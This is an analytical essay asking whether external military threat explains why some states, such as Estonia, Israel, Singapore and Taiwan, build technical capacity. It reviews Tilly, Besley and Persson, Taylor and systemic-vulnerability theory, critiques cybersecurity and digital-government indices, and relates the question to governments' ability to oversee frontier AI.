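# Does Perceived External Threat Explain Which States Can Govern Emerging Technology?

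## What is being asked and how threat and capacity are measured

Governments differ greatly in how well they handle new technology. Some run most of their services online, keep their networks working under attack and employ people who can check what a technology company tells them, while others can do very little of this. One of the older explanations in political science is external threat, meaning danger from other states, such as invasion, coercion or sabotage. On this view, a government that fears its neighbours cannot risk falling behind, so it trains engineers, sets up agencies and learns to manage technology that a safer government might leave alone.

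Four small states make the idea attractive. Estonia borders Russia and was under Soviet rule until 1991. Israel has fought repeated wars with its neighbours. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Singapore is a city-state between the much larger Malaysia and Indonesia. All four have a reputation for technical skill, and some rankings support it. The United Nations surveys digital government every two years. In the 2026 edition, South Korea ranked first of 194 states, and Singapore and Estonia were in the top ten, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The United States had only just returned to the survey's highest rating class.

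Cyber defence shows a similar pattern. In *The Mice that Roar*, Griffith (2020) set out to explain why Estonia, Finland, Israel and Singapore rank beside the United States. In a 2012 index from a Brussels think tank, Finland, Israel and Sweden ranked highest, and Estonia shared the next tier with the United States. In a 2017 United Nations index, Singapore came first, the United States second and Estonia fifth. Standard theories of national defence predict that larger states will do better than smaller ones, because they have more money, people and weapons.

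The puzzle now matters in practice because a handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and somebody has to check those models. If external threat makes governments technically able, then exposed states are the natural place to look for that skill. If wealth, education or allies explain that ability instead, the list of capable governments will be different.

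### Three kinds of capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it depends on money, staff, information and authority. Technical state capacity is the part that depends on scientific and engineering skill, either within government or available to it from outside. Three kinds of technical state capacity are easy to confuse.

The capacity to use a technology is the ability to employ it. Estonia's citizens, for example, can vote online in national elections. The capacity to defend is the ability to protect against attacks made through a technology, often with a computer incident response team, a standing group of specialists who deal with attacks on a country's networks. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, counted 139 countries with an active team.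 The capacity to govern is the ability to evaluate and oversee those who make or use the technology. European data protection authorities exercise it when they fine companies for mishandling personal data, and ITU puts their fines for 2023 at more than €1.9 billion. To do this, an authority must find out what the company did, judge it against the law and enforce the penalty.

A government can have one of these without the others. A tax office may buy an excellent system that no official can audit. An intelligence agency may know how to break into a phone but have no power over the company that makes it.

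To govern frontier AI, a government needs access to models, preferably before developers release them (pre-deployment access), which requires either a law or an agreement with the company. It needs staff who can design tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and who can tell a model that lacks an ability from one whose ability the testers failed to draw out. Those staff need computing power and secure premises. Some official must also have the authority to act on a bad result by delaying a release, requiring a fix or imposing a penalty. An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may have the skill but lack that authority.

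### Danger as outsiders count it and as leaders see it

Threat can mean either the danger that an outside observer would record or threat perception, which is how serious the danger seems to leaders or the public. The two can differ widely. Singapore has fought no interstate war since independence in 1965, so a count of wars would put it among the safe countries, yet its governments have long spoken and spent as though its survival were in doubt.

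Researchers usually measure external threat in one of four ways. The first is to count militarised disputes, incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. This count leaves out sabotage and economic pressure. It also misses the danger from a hostile neighbour that is deterred from acting. For great powers, it can overstate the threat, because they get into distant disputes that put nobody at home at risk.

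Counts of interstate rivalries are meant to measure lasting hostility. *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity* (Calderaro and Craig, 2020) uses the average number of rivals each country had from 2004 to 2013. It defines a rivalry as a relationship in which decision makers have singled out another state as a competitor and enemy that poses some military threat. That definition is partly about perception, although scholars decide which relationships qualify. A simple count has the weakness of weighting every rival equally, so a small country beside one overwhelming neighbour scores lower than a great power with several weak adversaries.

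Text-based indices count references to danger in speeches and official statements, so they come closer to measuring what leaders perceive. But leaders may exaggerate a threat to win a budget or play it down to avoid provoking someone. Opinion surveys measure what the public fears, which is useful in a democracy, but the public does not decide how to staff an agency, and pollsters rarely ask the same question in many countries over many years.

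Studies of cyber capacity have added two measures of threat, both weak. The first is the number of publicly known cyber incidents against a country. Calderaro and Craig use it but warn that many attacks go unreported and that some countries report more than others. A country with good investigators will also discover more of the attacks against it, so the count partly reflects the capacity it is supposed to explain. The second is a standard score of material power, built from population, raw materials and military strength, which an earlier study by Makridis and Smeets used to represent the threat environment. Calderaro and Craig object that such a score gives little information about the threats a state faces.

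The best measure of threat depends on how threat affects capacity. If it does so by changing what leaders want, researchers should measure perception, for which disputes and rivalries are proxies. But perception is also the measure most easily biased, because officials who already have a cyber agency have good reason to talk about cyber threats.

### What the capacity indices score

Most of the evidence on capacity comes from indices, and it is easy to read too much into their scores. ITU scores 194 countries out of 100 under five headings: laws, technical bodies, national organisation, training and awareness, and cooperation. A government official usually fills in a questionnaire and attaches evidence, and ITU staff check the submission. Each answer earns a full point, half a point or nothing. ITU then weights the answers by averaging the weights suggested by a group of experts, about 90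 per cent of whom work for governments.

ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an incorrect reading of the index. The legal section records whether a law exists, not how anyone applies it, and a single document, web link or photograph can be enough for full marks on an indicator. While checking the answers, ITU staff found many countries that had joined, or were joining, international agreements unknown to the official who answered for them, and such agreements probably have little effect.

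The results look odd if read as a ranking of ability. The top tier has 46 countries, including the United States, Estonia, Singapore and India, but also Bangladesh, Tanzania and Pakistan. Israel and China are in the second tier, and New Zealand is in the third with Libya and Myanmar.

The National Cyber Security Index works in a similar way. Its publisher, an Estonian foundation called the e-Governance Academy, gives two points for a law that regulates a given area, two or three for a specialised unit, two or three for an official committee or other format for cooperation, and one to three for a product such as a policy, an exercise or a website. The e-Governance Academy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a measure earns no points without public evidence, a rule that puts governments that keep their defences secret at a disadvantage.

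In August 2026, for example, the e-Governance Academy (2026) ranked Albania first in the world, with 98.33 out of 100. Albania earned three points for having a national cybersecurity strategy and three more for having an action plan, and the evidence for both was the same document. Albanian officials had supplied the data for most of the recent updates, although the academy's experts review every submission. The academy was also scoring a country it had worked with. According to the EU Delegation to Albania's *Cybersecurity in Albania in a new era*, it carried out an EU project to strengthen Albania's cyber defences after large attacks in 2022. The score may still be right, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it reflects greater ability and how much reflects more paperwork.

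Albania looks like a success for the threat explanation. Albanian Times' *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking* links the country's rise in the ITU index, from 64.32 to 86.51, to the 2022 attacks, which investigators attributed to Iranian state hackers. Euronews' *Which countries have the best cyber security?* (2026) says more generally that major attacks often force the overhauls that put small states ahead of large ones. That may be true, but a government under attack also has a strong motive to pass laws and publish strategies quickly, and these raise its index scores.

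The scores still have some merit, because a response team that runs drills is a real asset and agencies often need a law before they can act. Calderaro and Craig argue that countries with stronger institutions should also have more resources and will to improve security at the technical level. That is plausible across the whole range from Yemen to Sweden, but it helps much less near the top, where the puzzle of the small states lies. The indices also do not agree closely with one another. In Calderaro and Craig's data, the academy's index correlates with the 2014 and 2017 ITU indices at 0.66 and 0.71, which means it shares about 44% and 50% of its variation with them.

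Another kind of index measures digital government. The UN survey combines the scope and quality of online services with telecommunication infrastructure and human capital. All three bear on the capacity to use technology, but the last two describe the country more than its government. The index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers 42 countries and rates the policies and initiatives behind digital government. A country can do well on one kind of index and badly on another. Pakistan is in ITU's top tier for cybersecurity, but it ranked 119th in the UN survey (Radio Pakistan, *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index*, 2026).

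The last difficulty is that the rankings omit some of the relevant states. Taiwan is not a UN member and appears in neither UN ranking. A recent e-Governance Academy table of about a hundred countries omits both Taiwan and Israel. So of the four states that suggested the idea, only Estonia and Singapore appear consistently in the rankings.

### Why four successes cannot settle it

Suppose there are forty states, twenty threatened and twenty safe, and that five in each group have high capacity. Threat then makes no difference, since the rate is a quarter in both groups. But someone who picks four famous successes from the threatened group may wrongly conclude that threat builds capacity, because they have looked only at states with high capacity.

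Besides facing danger, the four states are all small, rich and well educated, and any of these traits might be the cause. Griffith considers whether each small state succeeded for its own reasons, and replies that a handful of successes spread around the world calls for a more general explanation. That is a fair reply to the charge of coincidence, but the general explanation need not be threat. Griffith deliberately chose small, successful states, with the United States for comparison. This choice suits a study of how such states organise their defence, but it cannot show how often threatened states succeed.

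That also requires looking at the failures and the safe countries, and the table below suggests candidates. The threat rows are based on rough judgements about wars, territorial claims and hostile neighbours, and the capacity columns are based on the indices above.

| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | Estonia, Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea | Armenia, Lebanon, Pakistan |
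| **Low threat** | Iceland, Ireland, Portugal | Saint Lucia, Tonga |

Some of these placings are firmer than others. Armenia and Lebanon score 38.33 and 20.83 in the e-Governance Academy table and fall in ITU's fourth tier of five. Pakistan's placing depends on whether one relies on the UN survey or ITU. Portugal and the United States both score 84.17 in the academy's table, and Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026) puts Portugal third in the OECD index and Ireland seventh. Portugal and Iceland might still fit the threat explanation because they belong to NATO and share its dangers, but Ireland is not a member. Ukraine is omitted because its results conflict. ITU puts it in the third tier, while the academy gives it 80.83, close to the United States' score.

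People who say that threat "explains" capacity may mean any of three things, and the cells that count against the claim depend on which one they mean.

The claim that threat explains capacity may mean that threat is sufficient, so that capacity follows wherever danger is high. Every state in the top right cell (high threat, low capacity) is then a counterexample, and one solid case is enough to refute the claim. The claim may instead mean that threat is necessary, so that no state becomes capable without it. In that case, the counterexamples are the states in the bottom left cell (low threat, high capacity), while those in the top right are consistent with the claim. On the placings above, both versions already fail, at least for the capacities to use and to defend.

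The third claim is that threat makes high capacity more likely, so a larger share of threatened states than of safe states should have it. No single country can refute this claim. Testing it requires counting the high- and low-capacity states in both groups, then comparing countries with similar wealth and education, as statistical studies of threat and cyber capacity attempt to do.

The capacity to govern would need a separate table, because none of these indices measures whether officials can test an AI model or make its developer change it. A state in the top left cell for cyber defence could be in the top right cell for the capacity to govern.

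## The view that outside threats make states build technical capacity

The argument that danger makes governments capable began as an argument about taxes. In the best-known version, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) argues that European rulers built strong states mostly by accident, while trying to pay for wars. If that is right, similar pressure might explain why threatened governments today train engineers and set up cyber agencies. Economists later worked out when a threatened government should invest in its own abilities, and political scientists extended the idea from taxes to technology.

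### Paying for war

A king who wanted to hold off his rivals needed soldiers, whom he had to pay, feed and arm. He could plunder or sell land for a while, but steady money had to come from taxes and loans. To tax people, officials had to find out who owned what, collect a share of it and keep accounts. According to Tilly, this left behind tax agencies, police forces, courts, exchequers and account keepers. Standing armies added supply offices, war industries and eventually schools.

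In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris for a war against the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the French national debt was 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. After a war, taxes and spending rarely fell back to their earlier levels, a pattern economists call a ratchet effect. This means a state can keep the capacity it built in response to a threat after the threat has passed.

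Tilly's general rule was that the costlier the activity, the more organisation it left behind. Prussia had few people and large neighbours, so matching their armies required an immense bureaucracy. England could tax a busy trade cheaply and got by with a small one. But the size of an administration is a poor guide to its skill. Portugal built a massive structure to shut its competitors out of the spice trade, but failed to keep them out.

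Ordinary people also resisted paying, and where they resisted hard, rulers gave them guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. War was only the occasion for these concessions, which came from bargaining over who would pay. They are the part of this history most relevant to the capacity to govern, because a state needs courts and assemblies to hold powerful people to account.

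Tilly admitted that the essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and others have since looked for some. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) asked why constant war coincided with strong states in Europe after 1500 but not in medieval Europe, precolonial Bali or the China of the Warring States period (475 to 221 BC). The Chinese example is doubtful, because many historians credit Qin, the kingdom that won those wars, with an effective bureaucracy.

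Gennaioli and Voth argue that threat leads states to build tax offices only when money helps win battles. When it doesn't, a rich ruler is about as likely to lose as a poor one, so higher revenue mainly makes a state more attractive to attack, and the prospect of war discourages investment. Cannon made money more important because they could knock down medieval walls within hours, and the earth-and-brick fortresses that could withstand them were ruinously expensive. So were the permanent armies that firearms training required. In data on 374 battles, Gennaioli and Voth found that financial resources became increasingly important for winning.

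If the same condition holds for technology, leaders under threat will build whichever capacity they believe survival depends on, and may neglect the rest. For example, a government that fears sabotage of its power grid has much more reason to hire network defenders than people who can audit a supplier of tax software.

### When a government invests in itself

Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* turns the historical argument into a model with two periods and two groups, one of which holds power in each period. In the first period, the government can invest in fiscal capacity, which sets the largest share of income the state can tax, and in legal capacity, the ability to enforce contracts. In the second period, whichever group then holds power can either spend the revenue on public goods, such as defence, or give it to its own members. The first government must decide how much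 capacity to build before it knows how badly the country will need defence. It knows only how likely a high need is, and a greater risk of war makes a high need more likely.

The government should keep building until one more unit of capacity costs as much as it can expect to gain from it. A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Let *p* be the chance of war, and let a unit of revenue be worth *W* in war, *P* in peace and 1 if taxpayers keep it. If building *x* units of capacity costs *x*²/2, the last unit costs *x*, so the government should stop where

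*x* = *pW* + (1 − *p*)*P* − 1.

Besley and Persson's own version is more general, since it allows any pattern of values for public goods and lets the two groups differ in wealth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of revenue is worth 3 in war and 1.2 in peace. If the chance of war is 0.1, the expected value of that unit is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.38. If the chance rises to 0.4, the expected value is 1.92. Investment equals this value minus the 1 that taxpayers would otherwise have kept, so it is 0.38 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. The value of revenue rises by 39 per cent, but investment becomes about 2.4 times as large. A moderate increase in danger has this large an effect because collecting taxes was barely worthwhile in the safer country.

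A war that has already started discourages investment in capacity, because money that goes to the tax office this year cannot go to the army. If a unit of money is worth 3 this year instead of 1.2, building capacity is 2.5 times as expensive, and investment at the higher level of danger drops from 0.92 to about 0.37, slightly less than in the safe country. Besley and Persson derive the general result that investment rises with the expected future need for public goods and falls with the need today. On this reasoning, a government builds the most capacity when it faces a serious danger that has not yet arrived.

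All of this assumes that the whole country gains from the revenue. Suppose instead that two equal factions pay equal taxes and that in peacetime the faction in power keeps everything. For each unit of tax it pays, a faction gets back 2 if it is in power and nothing if it is not. A faction with an even chance of holding power therefore expects to get back 1 on average in peacetime, and a faction with a one in four chance expects 0.5. In war both factions want defence, which is still worth 3 to each.

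| How the country uses revenue | Investment if the chance of war is 0.1 | Investment if the chance of war is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone, in war and peace | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| For everyone in war; for the faction in power in peace (rulers have an even chance of keeping power) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The same, but rulers have a one in four chance of keeping power | 0 | 0.50 |
| For the faction in power, mostly even in war (one in four chance of keeping power) | 0 | 0 |

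The quarrel over peacetime money lowers investment at both levels of danger, but it also makes danger matter more. When rulers have an even chance of keeping power, the rise in danger quadruples investment, because defence is the only purpose on which the factions agree. Rulers who expect to lose power invest only because of the danger. The model therefore supports the threat explanation in divided countries, where one might least expect it.

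That support depends on the factions agreeing about defence. In the bottom row, defence is worth 3 to the faction in power and only 0.2 to the other, perhaps because the army may turn on that faction. Rulers with a one in four chance of keeping power then value wartime revenue at 0.9, which is less than 1, so no amount of danger will make them invest. *External threats political turnover and fiscal capacity* models this kind of case, in which factions do not always share an interest in fighting an outside enemy and a war between states can lead to a civil war. Besley and Persson (2008), in *Wars and state capacity*, had already modelled the two kinds of conflict separately, finding that the prospect of external war generally raises investment in the power to tax and civil war lowers it.

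### Wars and taxes in 103 countries

Besley and Persson also compared their model with data. For each country, they calculated the share of years spent in external war from 1816 (or independence, if later) to 1975, which averaged 3 per cent. They related this share to four measures of taxation from 1975 onwards, allowing for each country's history of democracy and the origin of its legal system.

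Across 103 countries, those that had spent more of their past at war relied less on customs duties, which are easy to collect at a border, and collected more income tax and more tax overall. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the coefficients range from 0.56 to 0.76, so a country at war in a tenth of the years studied scored about 0.06 to 0.08 higher than one that had always been at peace. Countries with more war in their past also had more private credit and better ratings for contract enforcement and the rule of law.

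Besley and Persson do not claim that war caused any of this, and their data fit several other explanations as well as the threat explanation. They left income out of the regressions because wealth and capacity affect each other in their model. The results were much the same when they made income the outcome instead, so a history of war may simply be a marker of countries that are now rich. Some of the correlations, particularly the one with war, also weaken when countries are compared within the same region, and much of the pattern seems to come from the contrast between Western Europe and Africa. Strong states may also start more wars.

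### Creative insecurity

The extension to technology grew out of the difficulty of explaining innovation by domestic institutions. In *National innovation rates*, the political scientist Taylor (2007) reviewed decades of research on the domestic institutions that are supposed to make countries inventive. He found that an institution that seemed to explain one country's success usually failed to do so elsewhere. Studies of the United States credited military procurement, strong antitrust action, small firms and universities. Studies of Japan credited government control over trade and investment, cooperative labour relations and particular management techniques. Stable democracy was not a sufficient explanation either. Taylor's *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* lists 20 long-standing democracies that are not leading innovators, including India, Botswana, Australia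 and Norway.

On this evidence, many different policies can work, but it is harder to explain why some governments adopt and keep them while others do not. To explain this, Taylor (2016) proposes a theory called creative insecurity in *The Politics of Innovation*, which holds that countries innovate more when external threats outweigh domestic tensions.

On this view, a new technology moves wealth and power from some people to others, and those who stand to lose have good reason to oppose it through politics. A state telephone monopoly and its unions, for instance, may lobby against licences for competitors. In a safe country such groups often get their way, because leaders don't need better telephones to survive.

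An outside threat gives a leader reason to support innovation. Innovation lets a country make its own weapons. It also produces exports that pay for imported fuel and food, or replacements for those imports if an enemy cuts them off. A leader who fears invasion or blockade more than a monopoly's opposition will override the monopoly. The government then pays for research and education, and it helps people build networks, such as links between engineers and investors at home or with foreign firms and universities. Taylor thinks these networks matter as much as institutions because people share much practical know-how only through such contacts.

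In Taylor's theory, an external threat leads a state to build technical capacity only when it outweighs domestic tension. If a leader's greatest danger is a coup, a separatist region or a strike, new technology may strengthen the leader's opponents. Taylor counts economic competition as an external threat, along with danger from other states.

Taylor's simplest evidence is a set of correlations between national innovation rates from 1975 to 1995 and five levels of conflict: no militarised action, threats of force, displays of force, uses of force and war. Higher levels of conflict went with higher innovation rates, but the correlations are modest. Taylor's scale stops at 0.35, and even a correlation of that size would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation between countries. Great powers may also distort the relationship. The United States patents heavily and uses force often,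 but few people would attribute its inventions to fear of invasion.

In a second comparison, closer to the theory, Taylor placed 34 countries on a five-point scale from strongly domestic to strongly external threats and compared this balance with their innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. The signs that external threats outweigh domestic ones include few strikes, low inequality, heavy dependence on imported food and energy, a long recent history of external conflict and no recent civil war. Only the history of external conflict directly measures military danger from other states. Strikes and inequality could affect innovation in other ways, for example through schooling, so a strong link between the scale and innovation would not show that external threats were the cause.

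The choice of countries also matters. Israel, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Finland are among the 34, but Pakistan, Egypt, Syria and Iran are not, though they too have dangerous neighbours. Taylor could fairly answer that domestic tensions in those four countries outweigh the threats from abroad, so the theory would not predict innovation there. But that answer works only if someone scores the tensions without first looking at the patents. Otherwise, any threatened country that fails to innovate can be classed as having too much domestic tension.

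*The Politics of Innovation* (2017), an unsigned review with the same title as the book, raises the similar worry that other experts may disagree with Taylor's qualitative judgements of how threatened a country felt. Taylor treats the book's case studies, which include Israel, Taiwan, Ireland and Mexico, as checks on whether the idea is plausible, not as decisive tests. The review adds that the threat must be serious and fairly long-term, because a country about to be attacked will put everything into immediate defence. Besley and Persson's model gives the same result for taxes in a different way, which makes the point more credible.

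### The states that disappeared

War can raise the share of capable states by eliminating weak ones, even if no state improves. Suppose five of ten kingdoms collect taxes well, five do not, and no ruler ever reforms anything. Over a century, neighbours conquer four of the weak kingdoms. Five of the six survivors are strong, so a historian who looks only at them may wrongly conclude that war taught rulers how to tax. This survivorship bias is a real concern for European history. Tilly notes that each large war generally left fewer states than had entered it, and that any state that neglected war was likely to disappear. Besley and Persson list the same bias among the weaknesses of their data.

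The best reply to the objection that weak states simply disappeared is to follow the same states over time. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure, the tax taken per person relative to a local urban wage. In England it rose from 1.5 in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780. The disappearance of weak states cannot explain a rise within one surviving state, so some governments became more capable while under threat.

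Other governments under threat did not strengthen their ability to tax. Ottoman tax pressure slipped from 1.7 to 1.5 over roughly the same period. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only a twentieth of it by 1780, and its neighbours soon divided up all of its territory. Gennaioli and Voth explain the difference by how hard it was for a ruler to take control of taxation from local nobles. Rulers who could do so easily centralised and competed, while the others had too little chance in war to justify the effort and invested less as competition grew. Taliaferro (2006) argues in *State building for future wars* that vulnerability gives states in general a reason to copy the leading powers or to innovate against them, but that they do not always do so in time or in the same way.

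Both processes were at work in Europe, but only one is still strong. Conquest has become rare, and a weak state with a hostile neighbour now usually survives. If the removal of weak states produced a good part of the old correlation between threat and capacity, that correlation should be weaker today than it was in 1700.

### Wars outside Europe

Tilly did not expect the European pattern to repeat. European rulers had to get the means of war from their own subjects, and the bargaining put limits on both. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got their weapons and military training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union, while other powers guaranteed their borders. Their rulers had less need to tax their subjects and therefore less need to make concessions to them. In such a country the army can overshadow every other institution, and a new threat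 may bring it more equipment without improving tax collection.

A defender of the threat explanation can accept this and argue that it confirms the mechanism, because danger builds capacity when rulers have to find the means at home, and a generous patron removes that need. Besley and Persson also cite scholars who trace the weakness of many African states to the scarcity of external war, which would mean that these states lacked the threat needed to build capacity.

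That answer explains a good deal, but not the cases that made the idea attractive. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel all had American patronage and still became highly capable. Something else must separate them from the client states that stayed weak. It might be how far domestic factions agreed, as in the worked example, or a shortage of resources, as in the theory of systemic vulnerability.

### Inventive firms and capable officials

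Taylor's innovation rates count patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Most patents come from firms, so a country with innovative firms can score highly even if its government cannot tell whether its own computer systems work.

Atanassov and Nanda (2026), in *Crowding-out Innovation*, found that after unexpected increases in American defence spending, companies spent less on research and development, and the scale, novelty and economic value of their innovation later declined. The decline was stronger among firms that had trouble raising money, which suggests that government borrowing had absorbed funds they would have used. A rise in defence spending is not the same as a rise in threat. But the government may have gained some skill with the money while corporate innovation declined, so corporate innovation can be a misleading sign of what officials can do.

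The reply is that innovation on Taylor's path takes able officials to choose which research to fund, negotiate with foreign suppliers and notice when a programme is failing. The state can also hire or consult the engineers whom the country trains for industry. This argument is fairly convincing for the capacities to use and to defend.

Creative insecurity explains the capacity to govern technology less convincingly than the capacity to produce it, partly because the theory holds that threat helps leaders override the people a new technology harms. Some of those people are monopolists protecting their profits, but others have complaints that a regulator ought to hear, and overseeing a technology sometimes means slowing it down on their behalf. A government could become better at producing technology because it had become less willing to restrain it.

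Besley and Persson's data include one measure relevant to supervising companies, a World Bank ranking of how well the law protects investors against self-dealing by directors. A history of war had no detectable relationship with this ranking (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.21), but a history of parliamentary democracy did (coefficient 0.34). The result is weak evidence because the ranking covers only written rules in one area of law, though it fits Tilly's account, in which courts and assemblies came from people who resisted their rulers.

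## The view that threat works only alongside scarcity and small size

South Vietnam, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel received more aid than any other developing countries between the early 1950s and the mid-1970s, according to a comparison cited in *Threat perception and developmental states in Northeast Asia* (Zhu, 2001). Each had an enemy that rejected its existence as a state, and each depended on the United States. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel became technically capable, but South Vietnam fell in 1975.

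Contrasts like this have led some scholars to argue that external threat builds capacity only when other conditions are present, though they disagree about which ones. Some point to scarce resources and a restless population, and others to a danger that lasts for decades without turning into war. For cyber defence, the other condition may be a long-standing practice, common in small exposed countries, of involving firms and civilians in defending the state.

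### Rulers without easy money

The best-known theory of this kind is systemic vulnerability, the idea that rulers build capable agencies when they face outside danger, scarce resources and popular pressure at once. Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005) set it out in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*. A developmental state has institutions that give it a strong capacity to promote economic development. Its officials follow rules and deal openly with whole industries, whereas officials in a clientelist system do favours for particular firms.

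The argument has three premises. First, rulers who see intense conflict, either among the elite or in society at large, try to broaden their support, which costs money because people expect something in return, such as schools or help for farmers. Second, an external threat forces the same rulers to pay for defence. Third, they have no oil or other valuable export that would pay for both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that national income is 500 and the government taxes a fifth of it, collecting 100. It needs 50 for the army and 70 for schools and villages, so it is 20 short. Oil revenue of 20 would close the gap, as would a peace treaty that cut the army's cost to 30 or a population that accepted 50 for schools and villages. If none of these is available and the rulers are afraid to raise the tax rate, national income has to grow to 600.

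Rulers could pursue that growth by holding down wages and selling cheap exports, but this would anger the people they are trying to calm. Instead, they have to make workers more productive and move into more sophisticated goods. According to Doner and Ritchie, this takes agencies that can set broad economic goals, exchange information with firms, monitor their performance and make believable commitments. Monitoring is the closest of these to the capacity to govern. An official who can tell that a shipyard is wasting a subsidised loan has some of the skill needed to oversee a technology company, although the official's purpose is to raise output, not to protect people from the product.

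As the invented numbers illustrate, the pressure on rulers depends on the size of the gap, so the three conditions can partly substitute for one another. A state with some oil and a very threatening neighbour may be as short of money as a state with no oil and a moderately threatening one. If so, asking only whether each condition is present or absent is too simple.

### Seven Asian countries

Doner and Ritchie compare South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. After the Second World War, the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore feared both attack and popular discontent, and none had a major export commodity whose revenue it could use to placate the public. They started with rural development, education and industries that replaced imports, then promoted labour-intensive exports and finally more advanced products. Each step required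 better planning and closer supervision of firms than the one before.

In the other four countries, rulers faced no comparable outside threat and rarely ran short of revenue. They could limit themselves to protecting property rights and keeping prices stable.

Malaysia shows what popular pressure may achieve without the other two conditions. In *Structural Transformation, Late-Late Development and Political Order*, Lavers (2023) describes how a communist insurgency and Malay anger at ethnic inequality pushed the government to invest in the countryside and, from the early 1970s, in factories that employed many people. Low-cost manufacturing boomed, but for decades the semiconductor industry mostly assembled products for foreign companies and had few links with local ones.

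The comparison gives the theory limited support, because the seven countries cover only a few of the eight possible combinations of the three conditions. The states that lacked a serious threat also had easier access to revenue, so the comparison cannot show whether threat or scarcity mattered more. A better test would include threatened states with plenty of oil, such as Kuwait before the Iraqi invasion of 1990.

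The claim that the four Southeast Asian states were safe is also debatable. Indonesia ran an armed campaign against Malaysia from 1963 to 1966, and Thailand lay next to the wars in Indochina. One could reasonably answer that the campaign was short and that Malaysia had rubber and tin to sell, but that answer relies more on scarcity and less on threat.

Lavers doubts that threats alone explain the difference between South Korea and Malaysia, because the world economy also changed. As production spread across borders and technology advanced, building domestic firms from nothing became harder, and later industrialisers tended to seek foreign investment instead.

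Popular pressure is the vaguest of the three conditions. Doner and Ritchie write of restive populations, but Lavers notes that the governments of South Korea and Taiwan had suppressed workers and peasants so heavily that these groups made few open demands. Rulers seem to have handed out land and services in advance to make people dependent on the state. If so, the pressure was partly the rulers' own fear, which is much harder to measure than strikes or riots. It is unclear what the theory covers, because it is presented as an account of advanced industry but is also applied in its case studies to much earlier land reforms.

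Lavers applies the same combination of scarcity and fear of the population to Ethiopia after 1991, but does not give a foreign enemy a central place. The ruling coalition had little support outside its home region and no easy revenue, so it came to see industrial growth as necessary for its survival. It attracted some leading global firms, but they created far too few jobs, and by the mid-2010s the government faced a growing crisis. If this account is right, fear of their own population can give rulers much the same motive as danger from abroad, but neither guarantees success.

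### A long danger and an unreliable patron

In the 1950s Taiwan and South Korea had no oil, but they had American aid, which can relieve scarcity just as oil can. Zhu writes that after the United States hinted in 1959 that it would soon cut economic aid to Taiwan, the government there turned to exports to replace the foreign currency it would lose. South Korea's government also began to promote exports after aid fell by $100 million between 1957 and 1959 and was cut again in 1962 and 1963.

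These episodes fit the theory of systemic vulnerability very well, because capacity grew as easy money ran out. Zhu reads them as warnings that American protection might also end. A cut in aid makes a government both poorer and less safe, so the same events can support either theory.

For Zhu, threat perception depends on how much danger leaders expect and how much outside help they expect against it. The perceived threat must be extremely intense, because politicians and officials otherwise pursue their own interests and sell favours to business, which economists call rent-seeking. They will stop only if they stand to lose everything. The threat must also last many years, because industry takes that long to build, and, as in Besley and Persson's model, it must stop short of open war.

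American support helped create this combination. It made an immediate attack unlikely, which gave leaders time to plan, but it was unreliable enough to keep them worried. In 1963 the American ambassador in Seoul wrote that the Koreans had "a pathological fear of being deserted". After the United States began to reduce its commitments in Asia in 1969, South Korea launched a plan for heavy and chemical industries, including steel, ships and electronics, partly so that it could make its own weapons.

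The best evidence comes from the Kuomintang, which governed first mainland China and then Taiwan. It ruled the mainland until 1949, through civil war and a Japanese invasion, and was notoriously corrupt. Gordon Tullock, an economist who helped invent rent-seeking theory, said that watching the party at work had a lot to do with the idea. After fleeing to Taiwan, the party made every member register again and punished corrupt officials, including relatives of its leader, Chiang Kai-shek. It also carried out a land reform that broke the power of landowners. On Taiwan, the same party faced a severe and lasting threat instead of constant war.

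The Kuomintang's circumstances had also changed in other ways. Zhu notes that many mainland capitalists did not follow it to Taiwan, which had few of its own, so the state was much stronger than business from the start. Reform was easier because many of the people who would have blocked it were not in Taiwan.

Another explanation is that Japan left competent administrations in its former colonies, Taiwan and Korea. Zhu replies that the Kuomintang's officials came from the mainland and had no Japanese training, and that South Korea under Syngman Rhee, its president until 1960, was corrupt despite the same colonial past. Lavers suggests the two views can be reconciled if a state can inherit capacity and leave it unused until its rulers have a reason to use it. In that case threat would explain when South Korea started to develop, but not where all of its capacity came from.

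Rhee's government is an awkward case for Zhu as well, because it survived for seven years after a war that killed millions. Zhu argues that the danger in those years was lasting but limited in intensity, because the North was in ruins and Chinese and American troops deterred both sides. The danger then grew as the North recovered and American aid fell, and General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961. This may all be true, but a scholar who did not already know that Rhee's government had been corrupt might well have rated the threat in 1954 as extreme.

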